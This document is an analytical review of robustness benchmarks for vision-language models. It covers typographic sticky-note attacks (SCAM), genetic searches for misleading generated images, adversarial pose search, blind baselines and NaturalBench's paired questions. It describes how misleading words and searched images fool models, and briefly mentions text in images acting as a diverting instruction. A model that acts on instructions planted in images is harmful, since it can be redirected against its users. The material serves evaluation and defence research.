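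Training data make a large difference. Among encoders with the ViT-B-16 architecture, accuracy on handwritten notes ranges from 39.71% for OpenAI's version to 91.82% for one trained on part of CommonPool, a large pool of web images and captions. But the amount of training also varies. According to OpenCLIP's model names, the CommonPool version saw 1 billion image-text pairs, while the LAION-2B version in the table saw 34 billion. Of two encoders trained on DataComp collections of different sizes, the one that saw 1 billion pairs scores 80.10% and the one that saw 13 billion scores 68.39%. More training may well make an encoder easier to mislead, perhaps because it recognizes text better.

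The choice of training data also affects vulnerability when the amount of training is the same. Among the ViT-B-16 encoders that saw 1 billion image-caption pairs, the most vulnerable, at 71.15%, was trained on pairs that OpenAI's ViT-L-14 had rated as good matches. Westerhoff and colleagues suspect that this filter passes on the older model's weakness. That seems plausible, since a model that can recognize text in images will give a high rating to any picture that contains the words of its caption.

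The evidence on architecture is weaker. A vision transformer's patches are 32 pixels wide in ViT-B-32 and 14 in ViT-L-14, and smaller patches should make handwriting easier to read. As expected, ViT-B-32 does best among encoders trained on LAION-2B, at 74.68%, and ViT-L-14 gets only 62.53%. But ViT-bigG-14, which also has 14-pixel patches, gets 70.89% and beats ViT-B-16. Westerhoff and colleagues report that OpenAI's vision transformers resist the notes better than its ResNets, averaging 43.63% against 35.76%. Most of that gap comes from ViT-B-32, and without it the vision transformers average 37.9%. SigLIP encoders do better than CLIP encoders trained on the same data (75.80% against 69.04%), but there are only two models of each kind.

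Accuracy also falls as the note takes up more of the picture. Nobody varied the note's size while holding the scene fixed, so part of this trend could come from small or distant objects, which make the note look larger by comparison.

### The language model's part

All the LLaVA models in the study use OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336 as their image encoder. Classifying by cosine similarity with that encoder identifies the object in 33.85% of the photographs, while the largest LLaVA model identifies it in 84.85%. The encoder's output must therefore contain much more information about the object than the similarity scores reflect. LLaVA's language model receives the encoder's output for each patch of the image instead of one vector for the whole image, which probably makes it easier to tell a clock from a note beside it.

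Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that a larger language model makes a generative VLM more robust, but the gains in their results aren't steady. LLaVA gains nothing between 7 and 13 billion parameters, then gains 27 points at 34 billion. Gemma 3 loses 6 points between 4 and 12 billion, then gains 30 at 27 billion. The LLaVA comparison also doesn't isolate size, because the 34-billion version uses a language model from a different family. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, scores 71.01%, well below the 34-billion LLaVA.

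Westerhoff and colleagues tested whether the image encoder is the main weakness by retraining LLaVA-1.5-7B with a more robust one, ViT-L-14-CLIPA-336. On its own, this encoder's accuracy drops by 25 points on handwritten notes, compared with 65 for the original encoder. Inside LLaVA, the advantage disappeared. Accuracy fell by 44 points with the new encoder (from 89.66% to 45.48%) and by 42 with the original (from 97.16% to 54.69%). The new version also did worse on ordinary test sets such as MMBench. The team used one small language model and didn't tune the training settings, so the experiment hardly rules out the encoder as the main weakness. But it does show that one can't choose an encoder by its SCAM score and expect the robustness to carry over to the full model.

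Adding the warning "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the prompt also left the models about as vulnerable as before.

### Can digital words stand in for handwriting?

Writing notes and photographing them takes time, so most tests paste words onto existing images with software. Azuma and Matsui did this to ten standard test sets, and CLIP's average accuracy fell from 61.55% to 34.59%. The ten included ImageNet, and ImageNet photographs altered this way are called ImageNet-typo. Software also makes it easy to vary the text, and *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) varied the text's position, opacity and colour.

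Westerhoff and colleagues call digital words a reliable proxy for handwritten notes. Their matched images can be used to check this directly, because each model answers the same question about the same scene with a handwritten word and with a digital one. These are the average numbers of images per model, for encoders that score above 90% with a blank note.

| Outcome | Encoders | Generative VLMs |
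|---|---|---|
| Right on both | 648 | 741 |
| Wrong on both | 341 | 201 |
| Right on handwriting, wrong on digital | 154 | 96 |
| Wrong on handwriting, right on digital | 18 | 124 |

The two versions give the same outcome on 85% of images for encoders and 81% for generative VLMs. If a model's errors on the two versions were unrelated, the outcomes would match on only a little over half of the images for encoders and somewhat over 60% for generative VLMs.

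But for encoders, the disagreements mostly go one way. Digital words mislead the average encoder on 154 images where handwriting does not, and the reverse happens on only 18. A test with digital words finds 95% of the failures that real notes cause, but only 69% of the failures it finds also occur with real notes.

Subtracting 10 points from every score wouldn't correct for this, because the gap varies from model to model. OpenAI's ViT-B-32 and a much larger encoder, ViT-H-14-CLIPA-336, score about the same on handwriting (60.81% and 61.15%) but differ widely on digital words (33.59% and 55.64%). The digital test alone would therefore make the larger one look far more robust. Among OpenAI's four vision transformers, the gap between the two tests shrinks from 27 points to 19, 14 and 7 as the patches get smaller and the image resolution increases. Perhaps the coarser encoders can't make out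 much handwriting, so words mislead them mainly when clearly printed.

Generative VLMs average 72% accuracy on real handwritten notes and 74% on digital words, so digital words are good enough for estimating a typical generative VLM's accuracy. They don't reliably show which scenes it gets wrong, because over a third of the failures on real notes don't occur with the digital word. They can also be misleading about a particular model. Gemma 3 12B, for example, scores almost 13 points higher on digital words than on real notes.

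The choice between digital text and real photographs can even affect which defence looks better. In Azuma and Matsui's experiments, PAINT scored higher than their artificial word on digital text (49.93% to 44.20%) but lower on real photographs (55.00% to 64.52%). The digital and real sets contained different objects, so handwriting may not be the only reason for the reversal. Still, researchers should test a defence on real notes before claiming that it works on them.

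### Models from 2026

The newest model in the SCAM results is Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, so the results don't show whether 2026 models are still misled by sticky notes. The closest evidence from 2026 concerns speech. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) added a misleading spoken message to videos and left the pictures unchanged. The share of answers that matched the false message rose from 9.53% to 43.41% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and from 14.35% to 61.39% for Qwen3-Omni-30B. These increases show that misleading words still affect some recent models, but the same models could do better or worse on notes in photographs.

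Researchers are still working on defences. *QuISE* (2026) proposes one for generative VLMs and notes that text in an image can also act as an instruction and divert a model from its task, a risk that SCAM does not test. Liu and colleagues suppress the attention heads in CLIP that respond to text. In *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026), the image encoder takes instructions, and an instruction to ignore text made it more robust. A warning to the language model failed in the SCAM experiments, so giving the instruction before the encoder has finished processing the image may matter.

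### Forced choices and rare notes

The two-option format makes the scores easy to interpret, but it is an odd way to ask about a picture. A model asked an open question might reply "a clock with a note that says taxi", which is correct but isn't one of the options. The format also puts the misleading word into the question, where it could influence a generative VLM further. But it prevents every other mistake, such as calling the clock a barometer. Azuma and Matsui let CLIP choose among all the objects and all the written words in a set, which is harder, so their accuracies aren't directly comparable with SCAM's.

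SCAM uses only English words, all unrelated to the objects beside them. A deliberate attacker could choose more effective words. In *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (2024), the generative VLM itself produced misleading words to suit the image, and these reduced classification performance by up to 33%.

SCAM also has no versions of its photographs in which the note names the object correctly. Writing in ordinary scenes is mostly accurate, and a jar of honey is usually labelled "honey". An encoder that ignored all writing would do very well on SCAM but lose useful information everywhere else, so a defence also needs testing on correctly labelled objects.

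SCAM scores also don't include an estimate of how often misleading text appears by accident. If one scene in 200 (an invented figure) contained a word as misleading as these notes, the 65-point drop of ViT-L-14-336 would lower its accuracy over all scenes by about a third of a point. An attacker who could put a note in every scene would cause the full 65-point drop.

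## Generated images found by searching over descriptions

Sticky notes test a known weakness. Finding unknown weaknesses requires pictures of many unusual scenes, which can be hard to photograph, such as a green horse stretching in the fog. Zhu and colleagues used a text-to-image model to generate such scenes and searched for descriptions whose images a classifier mislabeled.

### The template and the score

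All the animal descriptions follow one template with seven slots: number, colour, appearance, gesture, background, weather and viewing angle. The animal stays fixed, and the rest of the sentence specifies that it faces forward and fills most of the picture. Each slot has its own list of words. The weather list, for example, contains sunny, rainy, cloudy, snowy, windy, foggy, stormy and humid. With eight words in every list, there would be $8^7$, or about 2.1 million, descriptions of each animal.

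The main generator was Midjourney, a commercial service, so every image cost time and money. Its internals are private, and a word can't change by a small amount as a pixel can, which rules out the usual methods for computing pixel noise. Zhu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm instead, which only needs a score for each description. The score, or fitness, of a description $p$ is

$$F(p)=\frac{N_{\text{wrong}}}{N}+\lambda\cos(u,v),$$

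where $N$ is the number of images drawn from the description and $N_{\text{wrong}}$ is the number that the classifier gets wrong. The second term is CLIP's similarity between the image and a plain sentence such as "a photo of a cat". Its purpose is to keep the cat in the picture. Zhu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1.

### One description through a generation

For each animal, the search starts with 20 descriptions made of random words. One might describe two green cats wearing clothes and stretching on a sofa on a foggy day. Suppose the classifier gets five of the eight images generated from this description wrong, and the CLIP similarity averages 0.24. The description's fitness is then 0.625 + 0.024 = 0.649.

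In the crossover step, the algorithm picks pairs of parents with probability proportional to fitness. If the 20 scores add up to 7.8, our description has an 8.3% chance at each draw, compared with 1.9% for a description that produced only one error in eight. Suppose its partner describes a brown cat with glasses, sleeping on grass on a humid day. The child takes the word for each slot from one parent or the other, so it might describe two brown cats wearing clothes and sleeping on grass on a foggy day.

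Each word then has a 1% chance of mutating into another from the same list. Each description has seven slots, so about 7% of children change. Mutation occasionally brings back a word that is missing from all the current descriptions.

The generator draws images from the child descriptions, and the classifier labels the images. The selection step then keeps each child with probability proportional to its own fitness, so a good description can be dropped by chance and a weak one can be kept.

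In each generation, the algorithm also shrinks the word lists by deleting two words chosen at random from the description with the lowest fitness. This is crude, since "foggy" could be deleted just because it appeared beside harmless words. But it reduced the number of queries from 201 to 127 in a test where the search stopped once the error rate passed 70%.

### What the search adds

In the main experiment, the search ran for up to eight generations against ResNet101, a classifier trained on ImageNet. It produced 20 descriptions for each of ten animals, with eight images per description. Zhu and colleagues compared these with plain requests for the animal, with random words in the slots, and with combinatorial testing, a software-testing technique that tries to cover many combinations of values with few tests. These are the error rates in per cent.

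| Animal | Plain | Random words | Combinatorial | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 29.2 | 76.5 | 78.5 | 89.4 |
| Horse | 0.0 | 54.5 | 47.0 | 95.6 |
| Chicken | 0.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 77.2 |
| Average of all ten | 4.1 | 36.5 | 37.6 | 84.7 |

On average, unusual content adds about 32 points to the error rate, and searching for failures adds another 48. The split varies widely between animals. Random words account for most of the errors on dogs, but they add almost none on chickens, where the search adds 74 points. Combinatorial testing, which spreads the descriptions evenly over the possibilities, does no better than random words.

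ImageNet has 118 categories of dog and only one of horse, which could distort these comparisons. Zhu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a ResNet101 fine-tuned on a balanced set of animal photographs. The average error rates were 1.0% for plain descriptions, 29.3% for random words and 85.7% for descriptions found by the search, so the imbalance does not explain the result.

Like a score on a filtered set of photographs, the 84.7% figure does not estimate everyday failure rates. The 36.5% for random words comes closer to describing how ResNet101 handles odd scenes in general, although that average also includes many images of green animals wearing clothes.

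### Other images and other models

Certain words appeared often in the most effective descriptions. Of 198 misclassified images, 61.0% came from descriptions with "green", 53.3% from ones with "stretching" and 46.3% from ones with "foggy". Zhu and colleagues wrote 12 new descriptions using such words, and the classifier got 72.9% of the resulting images wrong, compared with 29.3% for random words.

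On Google photographs, the error rates were 42% for such traits and 14% for random words. The ratio was similar to that for the generated images, but the rates were only about half as high. The tests on generated images were therefore right that these traits cause more errors, but they overstated how many. Part of the difference may be because a Google search could name a single trait, such as a stretching cat, while the generated images often combined several.

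The descriptions also caused errors with other generators. ResNet101 misclassified 93% of the images that Midjourney generated from descriptions found by searching with Midjourney. The error rate was 63% when DALL·E 3 generated the images and between 73% and 90% with five other generators. Without random-word error rates for those generators, we can't tell how much of the error comes from the search and how much from unusual content.

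The results on other classifiers are harder to interpret. Eleven other networks got between 86% and 92% of the images found with a ResNet wrong. AlexNet, the old network from the ImageNet-Hard comparisons, got 86% wrong, and the much newer Swin-L got 88% wrong. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that the classifiers share a weakness. But we would also expect similar error rates if many of the pictures didn't clearly show the animal, because a better network couldn't recognise it either.

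### Is the animal in the picture?

A generated image takes its label from the description before anyone has seen the picture, whereas a photograph is labeled by someone who has looked at it. If the generator draws the wrong animal, or a shapeless one, a classifier that correctly identifies what the image shows is marked wrong.

The search makes this more likely. Suppose one description produces clear cats, with a CLIP similarity of 0.25, and the classifier gets five in eight wrong. Another produces green blobs, with a similarity of 0.18, and the classifier gets seven in eight wrong. Their fitness scores are 0.650 and 0.893, so the search is more likely to keep the second description. Each extra error raises the score by 0.125, while the drop in similarity from losing the cat lowers it by only 0.007.

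The CLIP term seemed to help more than such a small term should. The volunteers' average rating for the presence of the animal was 8.1 with the term and 3.3 without it, so perhaps the code rescales the similarity. The rated images came from searches that stopped once the error rate passed 70%, and images from the main experiment may be less clear.

Still, bad pictures probably can't explain everything. If a share $h$ of the images were unrecognisable and the classifier got all of those wrong, its error rate on the rest would be

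$$\frac{0.847-h}{1-h}.$$

With $h=0.3$ this is 78%. About three quarters of the images would have to be unrecognisable for the error rate on the rest to fall to 36.5%, the rate for random words. Asking people to name the animal in a few hundred of the images would show whether that many are unrecognisable.

CLIP's role in the search is also a problem when the images are then used to test CLIP, as in the set that Jia and colleagues rebuilt with a newer generator, Z-Image. Rewarding high CLIP similarity to the true class favours images that CLIP is more likely to classify correctly, so any bias should raise CLIP's score relative to models not used in the search. Zhu and colleagues gave this reward a small weight, so it would rarely matter. Using CLIP as the target classifier would instead lower its score, just as filtering photographs with CLIP does.

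### Searching over pose instead of words

Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, start from a real photograph and change only the position of the object in it. One model cuts out the object and another fills in the background behind it. A third builds a three-dimensional model of the object from the single view, so that software can turn it, and a fourth puts the turned object back into the scene with suitable shadows. Six numbers describe a pose:

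$$\Theta=(\alpha,\beta,\gamma,\Delta_x,\Delta_y,s),$$

which are three angles of rotation, two shifts and a scale. One angle can take any value, but the other two can move only 20 and 10 degrees either way, so the search never turns an object upside down.

The search keeps a bell-shaped distribution over poses and samples from it in each round. It picks the ten images for which the encoder gives the true label the lowest probability, keeps the five that look most natural, and moves the distribution towards their poses. After 15 rounds, it produces a range of misleading poses with one at its centre.

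The team tested this on 300 images from 30 categories for each task. The table shows percentage accuracy for classification in the first two rows and for visual question answering in the others.

| Model | Original photograph | Random poses | Poses from the range found | Centre of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 98.0 | 62.6 | 54.0 | 18.0 |
| BLIP-2 ViT-L/14 | 84.0 | 57.0 | 52.2 | 18.7 |
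| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 68.6 | 56.3 | 54.3 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4o | 75.4 | 56.3 | 50.7 | 50.3 |

Searching makes a large difference for OpenCLIP, at least at the centre of the range. For the generative VLMs, random poses alone cause most of the loss (19 of GPT-4o's 25 points and 12 of LLaVA's 15). The search scored poses by how well an image encoder matched them to the label, and for GPT-4o it had to use a CLIP encoder as a stand-in. The sticky-note results suggest why searching has less effect on the generative VLMs, since LLaVA often named objects correctly when its encoder's similarity scores got them wrong.

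Putting an object in a random pose can also damage it, because the method cuts the object out, rebuilds it from one view and pastes it back. The two baselines, untouched photographs and random poses, don't separate this damage from the effect of the pose. A third baseline, with each object rebuilt in its original pose, would separate them.

### How natural are the poses?

Ruan and colleagues trained a separate network to judge whether an image looked realistic and physically plausible. GPT-4o supplied most of the training scores, and volunteers corrected them. According to the supplement to *AdvDreamer Unveils* (2025), the network's score came within one point of a person's on 67.82% of 175 test images. Two random scores on a five-point scale would be that close 52% of the time, so this is a fairly weak check. The score also measures how natural an image looks, but it matters more whether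 people can still name the object.

The supplement also compares the generated images with photographs that people took of objects in unusual poses. GPT-4o's error rate was at most 2% on the photographs, compared with 38.4% on the generated images. OpenCLIP's was 17% to 24% on the photographs and 82.0% on the generated images. A search should find harder poses than people do by hand, but artefacts may account for some of the gap, since the generated images scored lower for realism (2.7 against 3.1 to 3.3, on a scale from 0 to 4).

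The best evidence comes from a physical test. The team used OpenCLIP to find misleading poses for 12 objects, then filmed the real objects in those poses, producing 3,807 frames.

| Test | Natural pose | Generated image | Filmed pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, classification | 100.0 | 0.0 | 51.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, multiple choice | 83.3 | 25.0 | 33.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, yes or no | 100.0 | 25.0 | 45.1 |

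Ruan and colleagues conclude that the pose itself causes the errors. It evidently causes many of them, but OpenCLIP still recognised the object in about half of the filmed frames, after failing on every generated image. The sample is also effectively smaller than 3,807 frames, because they show only 12 objects and accuracy varied widely between them. OpenCLIP got 100% of the frames of the shoe right, 99.5% of the laptop and none of the water jug. The 51.3% therefore has a margin of error of about 24 points. Filming the same objects in random poses would have shown how much the search contributed.

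MM3DTBench is a set of questions about 215 generated and filmed images. Each question asks what the object at a given location is, such as the one on the right side of the table. The model either picks from four options or answers freely, and GPT-4 judges the replies. GPT-4o did best of 13 models, with 69.30% on multiple choice and 47.44% on free answers. CogVLM got 60.00% and 40.00%, and Claude 3 got 35.81% and 24.19%.

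These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't show how current models would perform. The results also include no human score for comparison. Some of the questions look careless, too. One published example lists "forklift" twice among its four options, and another is about a washing machine in a living room, where the odd setting could mislead a model as much as the pose could.

### Do failures on generated images predict failures on photographs?

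No study has compared a large set of generated images found by search with matching photographs. Some studies have compared ordinary generated images with real ones, and most found that scores change but the ranking of models does not. In *What's in Common?* (2025), multimodal models generally did worse on synthetic images than on real ones, possibly because the synthetic scenes had less familiar backgrounds and object sizes. *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) found that models agreed with people less on 50 synthetic street scenes than on 50 photographs, but the models ranked the same on both. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) found that a network can easily distinguish generated images from real ones, even with the latest generators. Models' errors on the two kinds of image were still correlated,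 but those models had been trained only on synthetic data.

The most detailed comparison uses drone images. In *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add debris to real aerial views of roads, and people checked and labelled the results. The study then tested how well four models detected debris in 200 of these images and 76 real ones. The scores are F1, which falls with both missed objects and false alarms.

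| Model | Real | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.542 | 0.443 |
| LocateAnything-3B | 0.518 | 0.395 |
| Rex-Omni | 0.467 | 0.262 |

The models rank in the same order, although only Gemini's lead over the other three is statistically reliable. Their errors differ more than their ranking. Rex-Omni's false alarms rose from 1.91 to 10.24 per image, so studying only the generated images would give a wrong idea of how it fails.

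In a second test, which used conventional object detectors instead of VLMs, even the ranking changed. The detector that came first on real images came last on generated ones, and three of the six pairs of detectors switched order. The detectors were within about 2 points of each other on the real images, so some of these reversals could be due to chance. The generated images also showed different scenes from the real ones, and in a separate comparison, they had far fewer small objects than photographs of the same kinds of scene.

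*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) uses generated images only to find photographs, so the final score doesn't depend on generated images. It looks for images in which a generative VLM reports an object that isn't there. The method adjusts an image generator's input until the VLM answers "yes" when asked whether it can see, for example, a leopard, while an object detector finds none. It then retrieves similar images from a web collection and keeps those that produce the same error. For PaliGemma, this found 221,700 images across 380 kinds of object, compared with 99,300 when the search used a language model's written guesses instead. Some of the errors would have been hard to guess, such as leopards reported in pictures of beads.

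These counts show that generated failures can lead to real ones, but not how often. The method searches billions of images and keeps only the successes. It also relies on a detector rather than a person to determine that the object is absent.

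## Paired questions about ordinary photographs

Many questions about photographs are easy to answer without the photograph. MME, a widely used test set for generative VLMs, includes questions such as whether there is a black giraffe in the image. Most giraffes are brown, so "no" is a safe guess, and a model that guesses gets the same credit as one that uses the image. *NaturalBench* tries to remove the credit for guessing by pairing every question with two photographs that need different answers.

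### Guessing from the words

A blind baseline is the score a model gets when it receives the question but not the image. Common sense and an uneven mix of correct answers can both raise this score. In MME, the answer to "Does this artwork exist in the form of a painting?" is "yes" 97.5% of the time, and when the question asks about furniture instead, the answer is always "no". Another set, MMStar, excludes questions that blind language models could answer, but in its questions about emotions, "sad" is the right answer about three times as often as "happy".

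The problem already existed in VQAv1, a dataset from 2015, where "yes" was the right answer to 87% of the questions that began "Do you see a". For its successor, VQA-v2, workers looked through up to 24 similar images per question to find one that changed the answer.

NaturalBench tested how well a model can score using only such patterns. It split each of six popular benchmarks (MME, MMStar, MMMU, MMBench, ScienceQA and AI2D) in half and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the questions and answers from one half, without the images. On the other half, GPT-3.5 scored well above chance, and on some benchmarks it matched a version of LLaVA-1.5 that NaturalBench had fine-tuned with the images. This shows how much a model could learn from the text alone, but it doesn't measure how much any particular VLM relies on the text. GPT-3.5 trained on half of each benchmark, whereas a model on a leaderboard isn't supposed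 to have seen any of it.

### Blind scores of recent models

Recent models do well without images even without such practice. *MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with and without images on six academic, medical and video question sets. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy when the images were missing. The sets included MMMU-Pro, a collection of college-level questions already filtered to remove those that text-only models could solve. The accuracies below are in per cent.

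| Model | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 |

With four options per question, random guessing gets 25%, so the 70–80% that remains without the images overstates how much the models get from the words. GPT-5.1 gained about 23 points over guessing from the words and another 28 from the images (the model's visual gain). Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 points from the words and 36 from the images. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro gained more from the words (25 points) than from the images (18).

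The wording of the prompt also affects a blind baseline. Asadi and colleagues normally asked each question as if the image were there, and models often described an image they had not received. When the team told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories. So a blind baseline that asks for a guess may understate how much a model can get from the text. The team also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. It beat both the leading VLMs and radiologists on new questions from the same set.

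Deleting every question that some model answers correctly without the image probably removes many good questions too. Asadi and colleagues did this with the three models in the table and lost 75% of MMMU-Pro, but if three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of the questions. The procedure is also a form of adversarial filtering, so Asadi and colleagues warn against comparing the models used in the cleaning with other models on the remaining questions.

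*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that for 2,190 of 4,751 questions (46%), at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. This count needs similar care because it combines five models' chances to guess. On the other hand, GPT-5.5 returned an empty answer to 79% of the questions without the image and 38% with it, perhaps because the 128-token output limit cut it off, so we can infer little about GPT-5.5 itself from the 46%.

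Other sets leave much less room for guessing. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), open models lost 34 to 61 points on the basic version of each question when the image was missing. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 522 visual tasks with the media removed. The model passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts but only 4 on all three, which suggests that most of the passes were lucky guesses. As a further control, *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) keeps the image and removes the question, because the answer options can also hint at the answer.

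### How NaturalBench finds its questions

NaturalBench deals with guessable questions by adding a second photograph that makes the guess wrong, rather than by deleting the questions, which would leave fewer of them. The team started by searching Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, for pairs that image-text models confuse.

Take two photographs $i_0$ and $i_1$ with captions $t_0$ and $t_1$, and let $S(i,t)$ be a model's similarity score for an image and a caption. The pair counts as a mismatch if at least one of these holds:

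$$\begin{aligned}
S(i_0,t_0)&<S(i_0,t_1), & S(i_0,t_0)&<S(i_1,t_0),\\
S(i_1,t_1)&<S(i_0,t_1), & S(i_1,t_1)&<S(i_1,t_0).
\end{aligned}$$

The condition holds if the model scores either photograph higher with the other's caption than with its own, or either caption higher with the wrong photograph than with the right one. For example, if $S(i_0,t_0)$ is 0.30 and $S(i_0,t_1)$ is 0.31, the first photograph scores higher with the wrong caption, and this one mismatch is enough to meet the condition.

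The team kept about 2,000 pairs that both a CLIP model and BLIP-2 mismatched. Annotators removed around 800 of these because one caption described both photographs. ChatGPT then wrote two questions per pair, working only from the captions. The answer to one question had to be "yes" for the first photograph and "no" for the second, and the reverse for the other question. Multiple-choice items used options A and B instead of "yes" and "no".

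Captions describe photographs imperfectly. For one pair, ChatGPT asked whether the motorcyclist was wearing a red and white uniform, and the answer was "yes" for both photographs. Two annotators therefore checked every item against the photograph, choosing one of the two answers or "unanswerable". The team kept an item only if both chose the correct answer. Otherwise, ChatGPT tried again, up to three times.

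They repeated the process on DOCCI, a collection with much longer captions, and found the pairs with LongCLIP, a version of CLIP for long texts. The English set has 5,800 yes-or-no items and 1,800 multiple-choice items, which make 1,900 groups of four. Another 2,400 items are in Chinese or Hindi. Annotation took about 500 hours and, at $14 an hour, cost roughly $7,000.

Most of the difficulty comes from the search for confusable pairs. When ChatGPT wrote questions for random pairs of Flickr30K photographs, InternLM-XC2-7B, an open generative VLM, got all four answers right in 84.5% of groups, compared with 29.0% on the confusable pairs. GPT-4o's score fell from 72.5% to 38.3%.

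The team says that the method doesn't target any particular VQA model, which is fair in that no question was chosen because a generative VLM failed it. But the team used CLIP and BLIP-2 to choose photographs, and many generative VLMs have a CLIP image encoder, so some selection effect may remain. The larger BLIP-2 model got 6.1% of the yes-or-no groups from Flickr30K right and 12.1% of those from DOCCI, whose pairs were chosen without BLIP-2. GPT-4o's scores were much closer, at 37.5% and 39.0%. A selection effect would produce roughly this pattern, although the two collections also differ in other ways.

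### Questions written to beat a model

For the earlier *Adversarial VQA* and *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, both from 2021, people wrote questions about an image until a VQA model got one wrong. The selection effect therefore applies to that model's score. This approach also requires training the writers, whereas the NaturalBench annotators only had to check answers.

Human writers, though, can ask about anything in the picture, while ChatGPT could only ask about what the captions mentioned. Jia and colleagues' 2026 audit also used machine-written questions to try to save labour, but researchers still collect questions from people. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) has 235 items that look simple to people, based on questions from students in an AI course. The best closed models lead open ones by up to about 10% on it, even where the two do about equally well on existing test sets.

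### Question, image and group accuracy

Each NaturalBench group requires four answers. In an invented example, one photograph shows a dog swimming with a stick in its mouth, and another shows a dog chasing a ball along a beach. The questions are "Is the dog carrying a stick?" and "Is the dog on sand?" If a model's only mistake is answering "yes" to the stick question for the beach photograph, its accuracy on single answers is 75%.

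Question accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly for both photographs. The model did this for the question about the sand but not the one about the stick, so it scores 50%. Image accuracy is the share of photographs for which the model answers both questions correctly, which is also 50% here. Group accuracy requires all four answers to be correct, so the model scores 0%.

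Random guessing would get 50% of single answers right. Question accuracy and image accuracy each require two right answers, so their chance level is $0.5^2=25\%$. Getting a whole group right requires four, so its chance level is $0.5^4=6.25\%$. The multiple-choice items have two options each, so their chance levels are the same.

A model that always says "yes" also gets 50% on single answers, because each question has one photograph for which "yes" is right. But it never gets a question right for both photographs, or both questions about a photograph, so its question, image and group accuracies are all 0%. More generally, suppose a blind model says "yes" to the first question with probability $p$ and to the second with probability $q$, and gives its four answers independently. Its chance of getting the whole group right is

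$$p(1-p)\,q(1-q),$$

which is highest, at 1/16, when both probabilities are one half. No amount of practice on the questions and answers can raise it above 6.25%. The team ran the GPT-3.5 experiment on NaturalBench too, and the blind model indeed failed to beat chance, with or without fine-tuning.

Group accuracy also makes gaps between models look wider. If a model's errors are independent and it gets a share $a$ of single answers right, it gets $a^4$ of the groups right. Accuracies of 97.5% and 80% on single answers become about 90% and 41% on groups, so the same errors produce a gap of about 49 points instead of 17.5.

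### People and the models of 2024

The table shows scores for a separate group of three people and for some of the models the team tested in 2024. The last column gives the group accuracy we would expect from the single answers if errors were independent. All figures are percentages.

| | Single answers | Question | Image | Group | Expected group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5 | 94.6 | 95.0 | 92.1 | 90.4 |
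| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 64.4 | 66.4 | 39.6 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2-VL, 72B | 79.9 | 61.3 | 64.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |
| Molmo, 72B | 76.4 | 53.9 | 57.0 | 29.3 | 34.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 67.3 | 37.7 | 43.8 | 12.7 | 20.5 |

The *NaturalBench* abstract reports that leading models trail people by 50 to 70 points. GPT-4o trails by 52.5 points when scored on groups, but by only 15.9 points when scored on single answers. The smaller gap is a better guide to how often GPT-4o would get an individual question from this set wrong.

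All four models got fewer groups entirely right than independent errors would predict. Their mistakes are spread across the groups, so fewer groups have none. This happens when a model gives the same answer for both photographs, since it then gets exactly one of the two right. LLaVA-1.5's question accuracy of 37.7% is also well below the 45% that independent errors would give.

### Which skills the questions need

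The team tagged each item with all the skills it requires, from one to eight out of a list of 27. The list covers kinds of object, attributes such as colour or emotion, relations such as which way somebody is facing, and kinds of reasoning such as counting. To answer "Are the two people looking in the same direction?", for instance, a model has to find both people and compare where they look.

The team reports that orientation and comparison are especially hard. GPT-4o scored 35.3% on orientation items and 37.4% on comparison items, compared with 39.6% overall. (The paper labels the skill scores as question accuracy, but they appear to be group accuracy, because GPT-4o's overall question accuracy is 64.4%.) These differences are small, and judging by the published percentages, only about 116 cases involve orientation, which gives a margin of error of about 9 points. However, all seven models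 with published skill scores did worse on orientation than overall, which strengthens the evidence that it is especially hard.

World knowledge looks at least as hard. GPT-4o scored 35.1% on it, and BLIP-3, a small open model, scored 5.3%, compared with 19.5% overall. The claim that abstract attributes, such as being helpful, are harder than colour is less convincing for GPT-4o, the strongest model, which scored 38.9% on abstract attributes and 39.0% on colour.

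Some failures have more to do with language than with vision. DeepSeek-VL-7B got 0.6% of the Hindi groups right but 29.0% after ChatGPT translated the questions into English. Translation made almost no difference for GPT-4o.

### Leaning towards one answer

To study the habit of repeating an answer, the team looked at the probabilities a model assigns to the two possible answers, $a_0$ and $a_1$, given a question $q$ and image $i$. The model picks $a_0$ if

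$$P(a_0\mid q,i)-P(a_1\mid q,i)>\tau,$$

where the threshold $\tau$ is normally 0. Suppose the difference between "yes" and "no" is 0.8 for the photograph where "yes" is right and 0.3 for the other. With a threshold of 0, the model says "yes" to both. With a threshold of 0.5, it gets both right. It had noticed a difference between the photographs, but not a large enough one to change its answer.

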